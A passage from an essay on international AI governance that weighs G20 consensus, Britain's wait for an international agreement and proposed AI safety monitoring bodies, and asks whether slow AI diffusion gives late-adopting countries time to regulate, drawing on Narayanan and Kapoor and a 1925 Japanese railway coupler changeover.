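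The G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold up an agreement. Until all members agree, companies can keep operating under existing national rules. The plan has to overcome American reservations and accommodate China's ambitions on a very tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico. Uuk reports that Trump has called the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "hoax". A smaller group of willing countries would avoid those vetoes, but without the United States and China it would have little direct control over where companies train the leading models.

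Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This effectively lets foreign governments delay a law that Parliament could pass alone. The case for waiting is that separate national rules might conflict or drive developers away. A reasonable compromise would be to make incident reporting compulsory now, since a British regulator will need that information whatever the G20 decides.

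Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. For countries with few regulators, a modest body that shared incident reports and test results might be more useful than an ambitious agreement that its strongest members ignored.

### Does slow diffusion buy time?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Slow diffusion would ease the dilemma for late adopters, who could watch what happened to the early ones.

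The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. New abilities may appear quickly, but hospitals and power companies have to test a system, change their procedures and satisfy regulators before relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, which would leave time to learn from small failures. They favor policies that make society more resilient over attempts to keep powerful models in few hands, partly because they think such control would be fragile.

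*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. If someone might use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, a government can try to avoid the attack by making the model harder to misuse or by prosecuting offenders. The hospital can defend itself by fixing weak software, and backups can remedy much of the damage if an attack succeeds. Jamie Bernardi and co-authors see adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, and expect it to matter more as more people become able to build advanced models.

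The hospital needs these defences even if it has never used AI, which is the main weakness in the argument from slow diffusion. Slow adoption limits the harm from a country's own use of AI, such as a bad diagnosis or an unfair benefits decision, but not the harm from attackers abroad. A poor country with online banking and few security engineers may be more exposed to them than a rich one that uses AI everywhere. Britain has one of the world's strongest AI safety institutes, yet its government suspects that AI tools helped attackers breach its welfare department in 2026.

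Late adopters may also have too little time to regulate. On recent trends, AI use in the Global South is roughly three years behind the North. The AI Act will take more than seven years to go from proposal to full effect. A late adopter that started writing a similar law today would probably not have it fully in effect before its use of AI reached the present level in rich countries. Borrowing rules and test results could shorten the process, but an agency would still have to hire and train people to use them.

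Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a high AI use share mostly reflects people asking a chatbot questions, which is far from letting AI run a power grid. That reply is good for accidents in safety-critical work, where governments also have the most power to require approval before AI is used. It is weaker for fraud and cyberattacks, which can succeed without any change in how the victim works.

Late adopters of railways could also use equipment that others had already tested. In July 1925, after years of preparation, Japan's state railway replaced the couplers on most of its wagons with automatic ones in a single day. A single owner could make the decision, and American companies had been using such couplers for decades. Countries that adopt AI late will usually get the newest models, which nobody has used for long. They could give hospitals and public services an older model with a known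 record, if its developer keeps offering it and fixing its security flaws.
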